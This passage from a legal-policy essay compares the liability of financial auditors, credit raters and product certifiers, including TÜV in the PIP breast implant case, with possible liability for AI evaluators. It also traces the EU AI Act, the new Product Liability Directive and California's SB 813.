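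$$L \times (p_{\text{careless}} - p_{\text{careful}})$$

where each $p$ is the chance of having to pay after a client fails. Suppose $L$ is 10 million dollars and careless auditors pay nine times in ten. If careful auditors pay only twice in ten, care saves them 7 million. If juries blame the auditor almost regardless and careful auditors pay eight times in ten, care saves only 1 million, and the sensible response is to avoid risky clients. Coffee gives an example of paying without fault. PwC contributed 50 million dollars to a settlement over the Brazilian oil company Petrobras after a judge had already dismissed the case against it, simply to avoid an appeal.

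Some American courts had gone the other way. New Jersey's highest court decided in 1983 that auditors owed a duty to people they should expect the company to give its accounts to, partly because it hoped this would make audits more thorough. The California majority pointed out that nobody had shown it any data to support that hope, but it also had no data to support its own prediction that auditors would abandon young industries.

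### Caparo: what is an audit for?

Shares in Fidelity, a British maker of electrical equipment, fell from 143 pence in March 1984 to 63 pence by the start of June. Caparo Industries began buying them and had taken over the company by October. Caparo then sued the auditors, Touche Ross, alleging that Fidelity's audited profit of 1.3 million pounds should have been a loss of over 400,000 pounds. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords had to decide whether Touche Ross would owe Caparo a duty of care if its allegations were true.

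The House of Lords held that the auditors owed no duty of care to Caparo, either as an outside investor or as an existing shareholder. Parliament required the audit so that shareholders could supervise the company together at the general meeting, but Caparo had used it to choose an investment. Lord Bridge added that a wider duty would entitle "the world at large" to use the auditor's expertise for its own purposes. Advisers could still owe a duty to someone they knew would receive their advice for a particular purpose, such as a house buyer who relies on the mortgage lender's valuation.

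An auditor can easily cross that line. In *ADT v BDO Binder Hamlyn* (1995), an audit partner told a prospective buyer of a client, at a meeting, that the firm stood by the client's audited accounts. The High Court awarded the buyer £65 million before interest. Huntley and Mirchandani (1996), in *Liability of auditors*, concluded that *Caparo* will not always protect auditors. An AI evaluator should expect the same treatment if it reassures a hospital about a particular model, knowing that the hospital is deciding whether to buy it.

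| Who sues over a careless but honest audit | New York | California | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A lender for whom the auditor knew it was reporting | Only if the auditor's own conduct also linked it to the lender | Yes, for negligent misrepresentation | Yes |
| An existing shareholder who buys more shares | Usually no | Usually no | Usually no |
| A stranger who reads the published report | No | No | No |

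Another reason to treat financial loss differently is that much of it is only a transfer. If Caparo overpaid for Fidelity, Fidelity's old shareholders gained what Caparo lost. When an AI system wrecks a hospital's records, nobody gains. Courts are also more willing to protect strangers from physical injury than from financial loss, so the auditor cases do not settle what an AI evaluator would owe to people a model physically harmed.

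### Clients and regulators as plaintiffs

Clients do sue their auditors. Manchester Building Society, a small mutual lender, sued Grant Thornton over accounting advice that the firm admitted was negligent. The UK Supreme Court (2021) ruled for the society but halved its damages because the society had also been careless, according to Conventus Law (2021). When a client fails, a receiver can take over its claims. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, sued PwC after Colonial Bank collapsed with $2.3 billion of undetected fraud. Coffee reports that a court awarded the corporation $625.3 million in 2018. PwC settled the next year for $335 million.

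A doctrine called *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault") can stop a client that took part in the wrongdoing from suing its advisers for negligence. It would probably apply to a developer that had misled its evaluator. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024) criticises the doctrine and argues that prosecutors should not be lenient with wrongdoers for having hired outside experts unless those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to work in the open. This concern resembles the worry about "liability-washing" in AI audits.

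Regulators sometimes qualify as intended readers of an audit. In *Arthur Andersen v. Superior Court (Quackenbush)* (1998), California's insurance commissioner sued Andersen over its audit of an insurer. The appeal court let the claim proceed because the law required the insurer to file the audit with the commissioner. A statute that required developers to file AI audits with a state agency might likewise give that agency a claim against a careless auditor, even if the statute didn't mention liability. Legislators should say whether they intend this.

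### Statutory liability and the 1995 reform

Cardozo left wider liability to legislatures, and Congress soon created some. If part of an offering document is false, Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers of the newly issued securities sue an accountant or other expert who agreed to be named as certifying that part. The buyers do not have to prove negligence, but the expert can avoid liability by proving that it investigated reasonably and had reasonable grounds to believe what it certified. Damages cannot exceed the amount of the offering, so an auditor knows the most it could owe under Section 11 before it signs.

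Most other federal suits against auditors rest on a general ban on securities fraud, under which the plaintiff must show that the auditor was at least reckless. Until 1995, a reckless auditor could owe the whole loss if the company was bankrupt. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 introduced proportionate liability, under which a defendant that did not knowingly break the law pays only a share of the loss equal to its share of the blame.

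Suppose investors lose 100 million dollars, and a jury puts 90 percent of the blame on a bankrupt company and 10 percent on its auditor. Before 1995 the auditor could have owed all 100 million. Under the Act it owes 10 million, plus at most another 5 million towards the company's unpaid share. The investors still lose at least 85 million. Congress made an exception for small investors. Someone with a net worth under 200,000 dollars who has lost more than a tenth of it can still collect in full from any defendant.

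The rule is fairer to auditors but worse for everyone who bought the shares. If it were applied to AI, it would matter mainly when a disaster bankrupts the developer and the evaluator is a large firm.

### Enron, Andersen and the new regulator

Enron, a Houston energy company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships it controlled. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron the year before, more than half of it for non-audit work. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents as regulators began asking questions.

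Prosecutors charged Andersen with obstruction of justice in March 2002, and many clients left before the trial began. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The US Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but the firm had already collapsed. Enron's investors eventually recovered about 7.2 billion dollars, mostly from banks, and Andersen contributed 72.5 million of that, or 1 percent.

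So a criminal charge and the loss of its clients, not damages, destroyed Andersen. This supports the view that auditors have a lot of reputation to lose, but the prospect of losing it had not made Andersen careful with Enron. Andersen's collapse also reduced the big audit firms from five to four, which made it harder for the government to bring down another. In 2005 KPMG admitted to selling fraudulent tax shelters, and prosecutors settled for $456 million without taking the firm to trial.

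Congress responded to Enron and similar scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Until then, the profession had largely set its own auditing standards, and its members had reviewed one another. The PCAOB registers firms that audit public companies, sets their standards and inspects their work, every year for the largest firms. It can fine a firm or bar it from auditing public companies without waiting for a disaster or tracing anyone's loss to a particular mistake.

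Inspection has not eliminated bad auditing. Coffee cites an international group of audit regulators that found deficiencies in 40 percent of the audits its members inspected in 2017, down from 47 percent in 2014. He suggests that a hospital would not be encouraged by such a figure for its surgeons, which is a little harsh because regulators tend to inspect risky audits, and a deficient audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. Auditors have also tried to cheat the inspectors. In 2019, KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen information about which of its audits the PCAOB planned to inspect.

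### Caps on liability in Europe

European audit firms argued that one giant claim could reduce the four big firms to three, and that they could not buy enough insurance to survive such a claim. Commercial insurers offer limited cover for the largest claims, and big audit firms rely heavily on insurance companies that they own. In June 2008 the European Commission recommended that member states limit auditors' liability by a cap, by proportionate shares or by contract, except where the auditor intentionally broke its duties.

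Since 2008, British companies have been able to limit their auditor's liability by contract, provided shareholders approve and the limit is fair and reasonable. Few large listed companies have done so. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long been stricter. It does not regard an auditor as independent if the client has promised to indemnify the auditor, but no such rule covers AI evaluators.

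German law used to cap an auditor's liability for a negligent audit of a listed company at 4 million euros. In 2020 the payments company Wirecard collapsed after admitting that 1.9 billion euros on its books probably did not exist. The cap was about 0.2 percent of that amount. In 2021 parliament raised the cap to 16 million euros and removed it for gross negligence in audits of listed companies.

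Coffee notes that penalties for auditors in America are often ten times those in Britain, yet he finds much the same failings in both countries. This is weak evidence, since the two countries differ in other ways, but it gives little support to the view that lawsuits alone will fix auditing. Coffee proposes that the regulator grade auditors publicly, on a curve, and that holders of perhaps 10 percent of a company's shares be allowed to propose a replacement. His proposal relies on shareholders who want a better audit, but the people whom an AI system might harm have no vote on the developer's auditor.

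### The credit raters refuse to sign

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. Buyers could not sue them under section 11, because an SEC rule exempted recognised agencies from being treated as experts.

The Dodd-Frank Act, signed on 21 July 2010, abolished that exemption in section 939G. But an expert is liable under section 11 only if it has consented in writing to being named, and the large agencies announced that they would not consent. Companies could still sell ordinary bonds, since no rule required their offering documents to include a rating. But for asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid out of a pool of car loans, mortgages or similar debts, the SEC's rules required the issuer to disclose any rating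 that the sale depended on. Without the agencies' consent, issuers could not lawfully include the ratings they were required to disclose.

Public sales of new asset-backed securities stalled. On 22 July, one day after the signing, the SEC's staff wrote to Ford Motor Credit, which lends to car buyers, that they would not recommend enforcement action if it left the ratings out. The requirement to include them remained in the rules. The letter was due to lapse in January 2011, but in November 2010 the staff extended it indefinitely.

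The agencies refused because the expected cost of lawsuits could wipe out their fees. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agency charges 500,000 dollars to rate a billion-dollar offering, and a successful lawsuit would cost it 50 million. A 1 percent chance of losing such a suit has an expected cost of 500,000 dollars, which is the whole fee. An agency could have charged more, but none had to, because investors and regulators still wanted the ratings and no large rival was willing to sign. Partnoy had described this protected position nine years earlier.

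The agencies kept rating the same kinds of bonds and investors kept using the ratings, so the new liability changed little beyond the contents of the offering document. Most of the money the agencies paid over the crisis went to governments. Standard & Poor's settled with the US Justice Department and a group of states for $1.375 billion in 2015, and Moody's settled for about $864 million in 2017. The main charge was that the agencies had misled investors about how objective their ratings were, which is closer to deceit than to careless forecasting.

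### How far the comparison with AI holds

Financial auditors work from detailed standards. By 1991 the usual guide to American auditing standards ran to more than 1,000 pages, and the California Supreme Court still thought that few audits could withstand scrutiny in hindsight. AI evaluators have no comparable standards, so a jury would have little to judge them by besides the disaster itself. In Fischel's formula, this brings the probabilities of liability for careful and careless evaluators closer together, which reduces the reward for care. Negligence liability for evaluators would therefore do little good until there were agreed standards.

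No national body inspects AI evaluators the way the PCAOB inspects auditors. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. *Ultramares* supports the point about records. The ledger, the invoices and the auditors' time sheets survived, so seven years later a court could reconstruct what the auditors had failed to check.

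The losses also differ. An investor can lose no more than the price paid for the shares, and section 11 caps damages at that price. Losses from an AI disaster have no such limit, and insurers have no long record of claims from which to price them. Even auditors, who have faced lawsuits for a century, struggle to insure against the largest claims. But they are large enough to survive a big claim, as PwC did after Colonial Bank.

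The argument that investors can protect themselves hardly applies to AI. A business that buys access to a model could demand its own evaluation or a warranty, and a court following *Bily* would probably expect it to. But someone whose bank or hospital goes down because of an AI agent never chose to rely on the developer or its evaluator. This is the best reason for treating evaluators more strictly than accountants. The concern that liability would be out of proportion to fault is a reason against this, because developers control what evaluators see at least as tightly as Osborne controlled its books.

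Judges who follow these cases will probably not let strangers sue evaluators over financial loss, so any such liability would have to come from a statute. Section 11 is a reasonable model because it names who can sue, limits the damages and excuses an expert that investigated properly. A legislature would first need to decide what happens if no evaluator agrees to sign, a gap that the 2010 episode exposed. If a law bars the release of a model without a signed audit, developers will press the government to waive the rule. The SEC's staff gave in after one day in 2010, and developers will have more at stake than Ford had in its car loans.

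## Product certifiers: the PIP breast implants and the EU's AI Act

When a careless safety check leads to a physical injury, American courts often apply section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a 1965 summary of injury law by the American Law Institute that many state courts have adopted. It covers anyone who undertakes a service for a client and should recognise that a third person's safety, or the safety of that person's property, depends on it. If the provider does the work carelessly and the third person suffers physical harm, the provider is liable in any of these situations:

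- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The provider had taken over a duty that the client owed to the third person.
- The client or the third person relied on the work.

In *Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher Corp.* (1967), a man injured by an exploding fire extinguisher sued Underwriters Laboratories, a private testing organisation that had approved the design. A federal court in Delaware applied section 324A and refused to end the case before trial. Two years later, in *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.*, a woman sued the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* after she slipped on her kitchen floor in new shoes from a brand that had the magazine's seal of approval. A California appeal court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because Hearst had endorsed the shoes for its own profit and claimed to have checked them. The court rejected strict liability because Hearst neither made nor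 sold the shoes, and the seal implied at most that it had examined samples and found the design and materials satisfactory.

Both courts decided only that the cases could go ahead, so neither decision shows what a tester ends up paying. The decisions do show that an injured stranger can bring the kind of claim that the court in *Ultramares* denied to a lender.

An AI evaluator could still avoid liability under the specific terms of section 324A. Missing a fault that was already in the model does not usually increase the risk. METR also has not taken over Anthropic's duty to test its own models, since Anthropic continues to test them. A victim's most promising argument is reliance. If a developer released a model because an evaluator had cleared it, that counts as reliance, even if the victim had never heard of the report. But the victim would need evidence that the developer might otherwise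 have held the model back.

### How PIP got past its certifier

The largest test of a certifier's liability to injured strangers concerns silicone breast implants made by Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France. EU law required PIP to get its quality system approved by a notified body, a private certifier designated by a government, before it could sell the implants. PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which first approved the system in October 1997 and renewed its approval three times.

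From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap gel instead of Nusil, the approved brand named in its file. TÜV announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel before the auditors came. Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper, reports that TÜV made thirteen checks at PIP between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach of the rules. French inspectors found the substitution in March 2010, after the implants had ruptured unusually often, and PIP was in liquidation within two weeks.

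By then PIP had sold nearly a million defective implants worldwide. The newspaper puts the number of victims at 400,000, mainly in Latin America. Of the 30,000 women in France who had the implants, more than half had them removed, and 7,500 of those had suffered a malfunction, leak, infection or inflammation.

PIP was bankrupt and could not compensate the women. Its founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison and fined 75,000 euros. PIP's insurer, Allianz, was some help to women treated in France. Le Quotidien du Médecin reports that a French appeal court held Allianz liable to 29 patients but rejected the claims of two who had had their operations in Italy and Canada. For most women treated elsewhere, TÜV was probably the only defendant with enough money to be worth suing. Its revenue in 2025 was 2.98 billion euros, according to TÜV Rheinland's *2025 Annual Results* (2026).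 TÜV's lawyer, Christelle Coslin, complained that PIP had committed the deception but was missing from the case.

### Ten years of contradictory judgments

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German pensioner, received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed. She sued TÜV for 40,000 euros, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's invoices and delivery notes. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the certifier's duties were.

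In *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body (the certifier) had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the purpose of the certifier's role is to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when a careless certifier must compensate them.

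That June, the German court dismissed Schmitt's claim, as DW's *German firm 'not liable' over leaky breast implants* (2017) reported. The last pending German claim failed in September 2023. In *PIP-Brustimplantate* (2023), TÜV Rheinland counts more than 240 German decisions in its favour, from 20 regional courts and 17 higher regional courts, and says courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain have also dismissed claims.

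French courts reached conflicting decisions on TÜV's liability. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV liable in November 2013, and TÜV had to make provisional payments while it appealed. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared TÜV in July 2015, and Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the women who had received the payments had to return them. In January 2017 the Toulon court nevertheless ordered TÜV to make provisional payments to another 20,000 women.

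France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, quashed the 2015 judgment in October 2018. According to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the appeal judges should have asked whether PIP's accounts would have shown that it was buying far too little approved gel. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. It accepted 13,456 claimants and rejected 6,205 as inadmissible. Three months later a Paris appeal court also found TÜV negligent, in a case brought by 2,700 women, according to Reuters' *French court orders damages for victims of PIP breast implant scandal* (2021). The Paris court limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006 to April 2010, which excluded several hundred of the women. A court in Versailles dismissed the claims of more than 200 women living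 in Sweden.

On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation ruled on these conflicting judgments. It confirmed that TÜV had breached its duties, quashed the Paris time limit and the Versailles dismissal, and sent the open questions to the appeal court in Lyon. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) notes that the parties can appeal against the Lyon court's decision. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more rulings by the Cour de cassation, in January and June 2024, that a certifier can be liable if surprise inspections could have exposed the defect.

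The sums for each woman have been modest.

| French decision | Women | Average each (euros) | Total (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional payments after the 2013 judgment, repayable after 2015 | 1,700 | 3,400 | 5.8 million |
| Provisional award, January 2017 | 20,000 | 3,000 | 60 million |
| Aix-en-Provence, February 2023 | 13 | 16,555 | About 215,000 |
| Award reported in January 2024 | 605 | At least 16,500 | Over 10 million |

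The 2023 figures come from the women's lawyers, quoted in Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). The last row comes from Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros in breast implant* (2024), which reports that most of the 1,319 claimants were British and fewer than half of them won.

At the 2023 average, the 13,456 claims that the Aix court accepted would cost TÜV about 223 million euros. TÜV could probably survive that cost, which is about 7 percent of a year's revenue. In 2018, the victims' lawyer Olivier Aumaître gave Le Quotidien du Médecin a figure of 6 billion euros, based on 15,000 euros for each of the 400,000 victims. That is more than two years of TÜV's revenue. Even one of the world's largest certifiers might therefore be judgment-proof if everyone affected sued and won.

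### Why French and German courts disagreed

The French and German courts disagreed partly because their laws differed. Under the French civil code, anyone whose fault harms another person must repair the damage, so the women needed to prove a fault, a loss and a causal link. Germany's Federal Court of Justice explained, when it referred Schmitt's case, that TÜV could be liable only if it had broken a contractual obligation or a rule that confers legal protection. The difference shrank in February 2020, when the German court accepted in another PIP case that the rules on notified bodies protect patients and that a certifier who breaks them can owe damages. The German claims kept failing after that, so the courts also disagreed about the facts.

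In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation relied on a criminal investigation into PIP's purchases. PIP's purchases of Nusil gel had dropped sharply from 2002, and in 2004 it bought none while making about 20,000 implants that supposedly contained it. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its database but left the Nusil records accurate. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onwards. The French judges treated the missing gel as an obvious anomaly that called for a surprise visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, since staff hid the unapproved gel only when they knew that auditors were coming. Asking the supplier would also have exposed it.

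TÜV replied that its auditors had no reason to suspect anything. PIP bought many raw materials for many products, so to spot the shortfall, an auditor would have had to pick out one gel, work out how much of it each product needed, and allow for existing stocks and cancelled orders. TÜV also argued that PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' until the end of 2009. By TÜV's account, the German courts agreed that a private certifier could not have uncovered this fraud with the means available to it.

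The French view seems stronger on this point, because noticing that a company bought none of its main ingredient for a year takes much less arithmetic than TÜV described. But the judges had some benefit of hindsight, since they knew which of PIP's many materials to look at.

Causation was easier to prove here than it would be against an AI evaluator, because PIP could not lawfully have sold the implants without TÜV's certificate. Timing was still a problem for the women. The Aix court had awarded damages for implants going back to April 2001, although it had found that the fraud began in late 2002 and that TÜV should have noticed it in November 2004. The Cour de cassation quashed that part of the ruling as contradictory. TÜV may owe nothing to a woman who received her implants in 2003, because the audit that should have caught the fraud had not happened yet.

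A duty that depends on warning signs also exposes auditors to more liability when they examine more, because they see more signs. TÜV lost in France partly because its staff admitted to having checked the purchasing department. An AI evaluator with employee-like access would likewise be more exposed than one that reads a single report. Legislators can avoid this by specifying what the auditor must examine. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires a surprise audit at least once every five years. For the riskiest devices, the certifier must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of materials bought match the number of finished devices. A similar rule for AI might require the auditor to compare the computing power a developer has used with the training runs it has disclosed.

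It is hard to tell from the PIP case whether liability makes certifiers more careful. In 2004 nobody had established that a notified body could owe patients damages, so TÜV's auditors had little reason to fear a lawsuit.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Better evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment that involved no lawsuits. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee, as PIP did with TÜV. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a random half of 473 factories over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

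The researchers made several changes at once in the treatment group. They assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a flat fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements soon afterwards. In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings agreed with the engineers'. The other factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

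The audits were close to worthless under the old arrangement. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly at the treatment factories, so incentives explain the result better than the auditors' characters do.

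Pollution in the treatment group also fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other factories, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had good reason to respond to honest audits because the regulator could shut them down.

So auditors can become much more truthful without any threat of damages if someone other than the client chooses them, pays them and checks their work. The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every treatment factory got all of them. It also did not compare these changes with liability, which might have worked too.

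Paying AI evaluators from a central fund, as in the Gujarat reforms, looks feasible, and a second team could repeat a test on the same version of a model. Random assignment would be harder because there are only a few frontier developers and not many more competent evaluators. The main difficulty is checking an evaluator's overall judgment. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again the following week, but no one can check by repeat measurement whether the chance of a catastrophe was really 0.1 percent. An evaluator paid for agreeing with a second team might also learn to guess what that team will conclude. The Gujarat reforms would therefore do most to improve the reliability of evaluators' statements about procedures and facts.

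### Certifiers under the AI Act

The AI Act uses the same system of certifiers, called notified bodies, that certified PIP. Article 31 requires these bodies to carry "appropriate liability insurance" unless the member state assumes their liability under national law or does the assessments itself. The duty has applied since August 2025. The act sets no minimum amount, so it is unclear how much insurance a certifier of risky systems has to buy.

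The 1993 directive on medical devices contained much the same clause, so TÜV had to carry insurance too. Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that a certifier can pay damages, but it does not affect whether the certifier is liable. An insurer owes nothing to a victim whose claim fails under national law, so a policy of this kind would have paid for little besides legal fees in the German PIP cases.

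Member states may choose to assume certifiers' liability, which would move the loss to taxpayers. This could attract certifiers who cannot buy enough private cover, but it would also create moral hazard unless the state inspected them closely or made careless ones repay part of the money.

Frontier models mostly fall outside this regime. Notified bodies assess high-risk AI systems, a category defined by use, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces. Most developers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance. The Act requires an outside certifier mainly for some biometric systems and for AI inside products that already need one, such as medical devices. If a company builds a frontier model into a diagnostic device, a notified body will examine the device, but its certificate will not cover everything else the model can do.

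The developer of the model has separate duties. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission. No outside body has to certify the model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

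The closest thing to an audit requirement is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025 that developers can follow to show they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test their riskiest models, as well as running their own tests. They are excused from outside testing if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. They also agree to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and not to take legal action against those who follow the code's conditions on responsible testing and disclosure.

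The code does not require evaluators to carry insurance or pay damages for careless work. Adding such a duty could backfire because the code excuses a developer from outside testing if it cannot find an evaluator. If evaluators refused to work under threat of liability, as the credit-rating agencies did in 2010, a developer could truthfully claim this excuse and release its model without an outside test.

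### The new Product Liability Directive

European victims will soon have a stronger claim against the developer itself. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and member states must write it into national law by then. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is strictly liable if a defective product causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or loss of private data. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software, unless the developer later modifies the model substantially.

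The directive deals with some of the problems of proof that AI victims face. A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include an unpublished evaluation. If the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The developer can rebut either presumption. It can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has removed that defence. This defence could become important for AI because AI safety is such a young field.

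The directive's list of liable parties includes manufacturers, importers and some online platforms, but not certifiers or evaluators. A developer cannot reduce what it owes a victim by blaming an evaluator that missed the defect. It must pay in full and can then seek a contribution from the evaluator under national law. This is more favourable to victims than California law, where AB 316 preserves a developer's right to present evidence of other parties' fault.

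Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes purely financial losses and property used only for business. Hugging Face would therefore get nothing for a break-in like the one in July 2026. Strict liability also does not help if the developer is bankrupt, because the directive does not require developers to carry insurance. French women with PIP implants already had a strict liability claim against PIP under the 1985 directive, but it was worth little once the company was in liquidation.

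In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on carelessness. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and created a rebuttable presumption that a defendant's fault caused the harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Europeans who sue an evaluator for carelessness must therefore rely on national law, under which the women with PIP implants won in France and lost in Germany.

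## California's SB 813: from protection against lawsuits to evidence in court

SB 813 is a California law about private organisations that assess the risks of AI systems. The March 2025 draft would have let a developer that passed such an assessment defeat most injury suits. Legislators removed that protection before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026, and under the final text an audit counts only as relevant evidence. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) collects the versions of the bill, the votes and the committee analyses.

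### Where the idea came from

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, developed the idea of regulatory markets. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), which she wrote with Jack Clark, proposed that governments set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one, so the regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of meeting the government's targets. Because participation was compulsory, the proposal did not need to offer companies protection from lawsuits as an incentive.

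In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), policy analyst Dean Ball proposed making joining voluntary and rewarding certified developers with protection from liability when other people misuse their models to cause harm. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection would not apply if a model injured someone without being misused.

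The campaign for a California statute came mainly from Fathom, a non-profit that sponsored SB 813. Fathom argued that private verifiers could update their standards as fast as the technology changed, and that developers would compete to earn their approval. It compared the plan with American financial reporting, where a private board writes the accounting standards. Fathom had a stake in the outcome. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff reported in April 2025 that Fathom hoped to become a verifier itself and thought only a handful of organisations would qualify.

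### How the protection disappeared

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. On 26 March its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private certifiers of AI models and applications. The bill first called these certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organizations and later independent verification organizations (IVOs). Certification would be an affirmative defence to claims for personal injury or property damage, so it would defeat a claim even if the plaintiff proved carelessness. The law firm Pillsbury called this defence a "certification shield". The only exception was intentional misconduct.

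A group of academics and civil society experts supported the bill because they thought ordinary agencies could not keep up with AI. Consumer groups, plaintiffs' lawyers and the technology industry opposed it, even though it would have protected the industry. The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider good safety standards, and that victims should not lose their rights when the standards were bad. Three advocacy groups said that if a certified armed AI drone accidentally shot down a passenger plane, the drone's developer would owe nothing. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear and that the attorney general's office was the wrong place to look for technical expertise. TechNet wanted California to rely on established standards bodies, and feared that companies would have too little say in the new ones.

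The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff also criticised the bill, writing in an analysis reproduced by CalMatters that it offered "near total immunity" and that businesses deploying a certified system could use the defence as well as developers. McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, and the committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 on 29 April. The Senate's Appropriations Committee then held it in May, ending its progress for the year.

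When McNerney revived the bill on 5 January 2026, he dropped the presumption. A new state commission would designate IVOs. They would still certify models, but the bill gave their certificates no effect in court. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7. TechNet now objected that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The Consumer Attorneys remained on the official list of opponents, although McNerney had removed the provision they had attacked.

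The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes another redesign of the bill. The commission would now write two levels of standards, one for minimum compliance with state law and one for developers that go well beyond it. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation, liked the voluntary and flexible approach. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, wanted the state to decide who is qualified to test advanced AI. The Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet warned of conflicting standards in different states. The clause that makes audits relevant evidence was one of the committee's own amendments, which the staff describe as a response to feedback from interested groups.

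In August, legislators dropped the commission and gave a reduced set of tasks to an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, after the Assembly's Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars. On 30 August the Assembly passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate accepted the changes by 37 to 0. Anthropic supported the final version because it wanted qualified outsiders to "check the homework" of AI developers. So did Encode, an AI policy group that had earlier asked for the legislature to appoint some of the commissioners. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, still opposed the bill because it thought a state scheme was premature and feared that audits would become a de facto expectation once courts gave them weight.

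### What the signed law does

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Grounds for suspension include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The January 2026 version also let the state remove an IVO after a model the IVO had approved caused a material harm of the kind the IVO was supposed to check for, but the final list omits that ground. The law also does not require IVOs to carry insurance, whereas the EU's AI Act requires its certifiers to do so.

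Under Section 8898.4(a), nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop, deploy or operate an AI system in California. The section also provides that the law does not create liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard.

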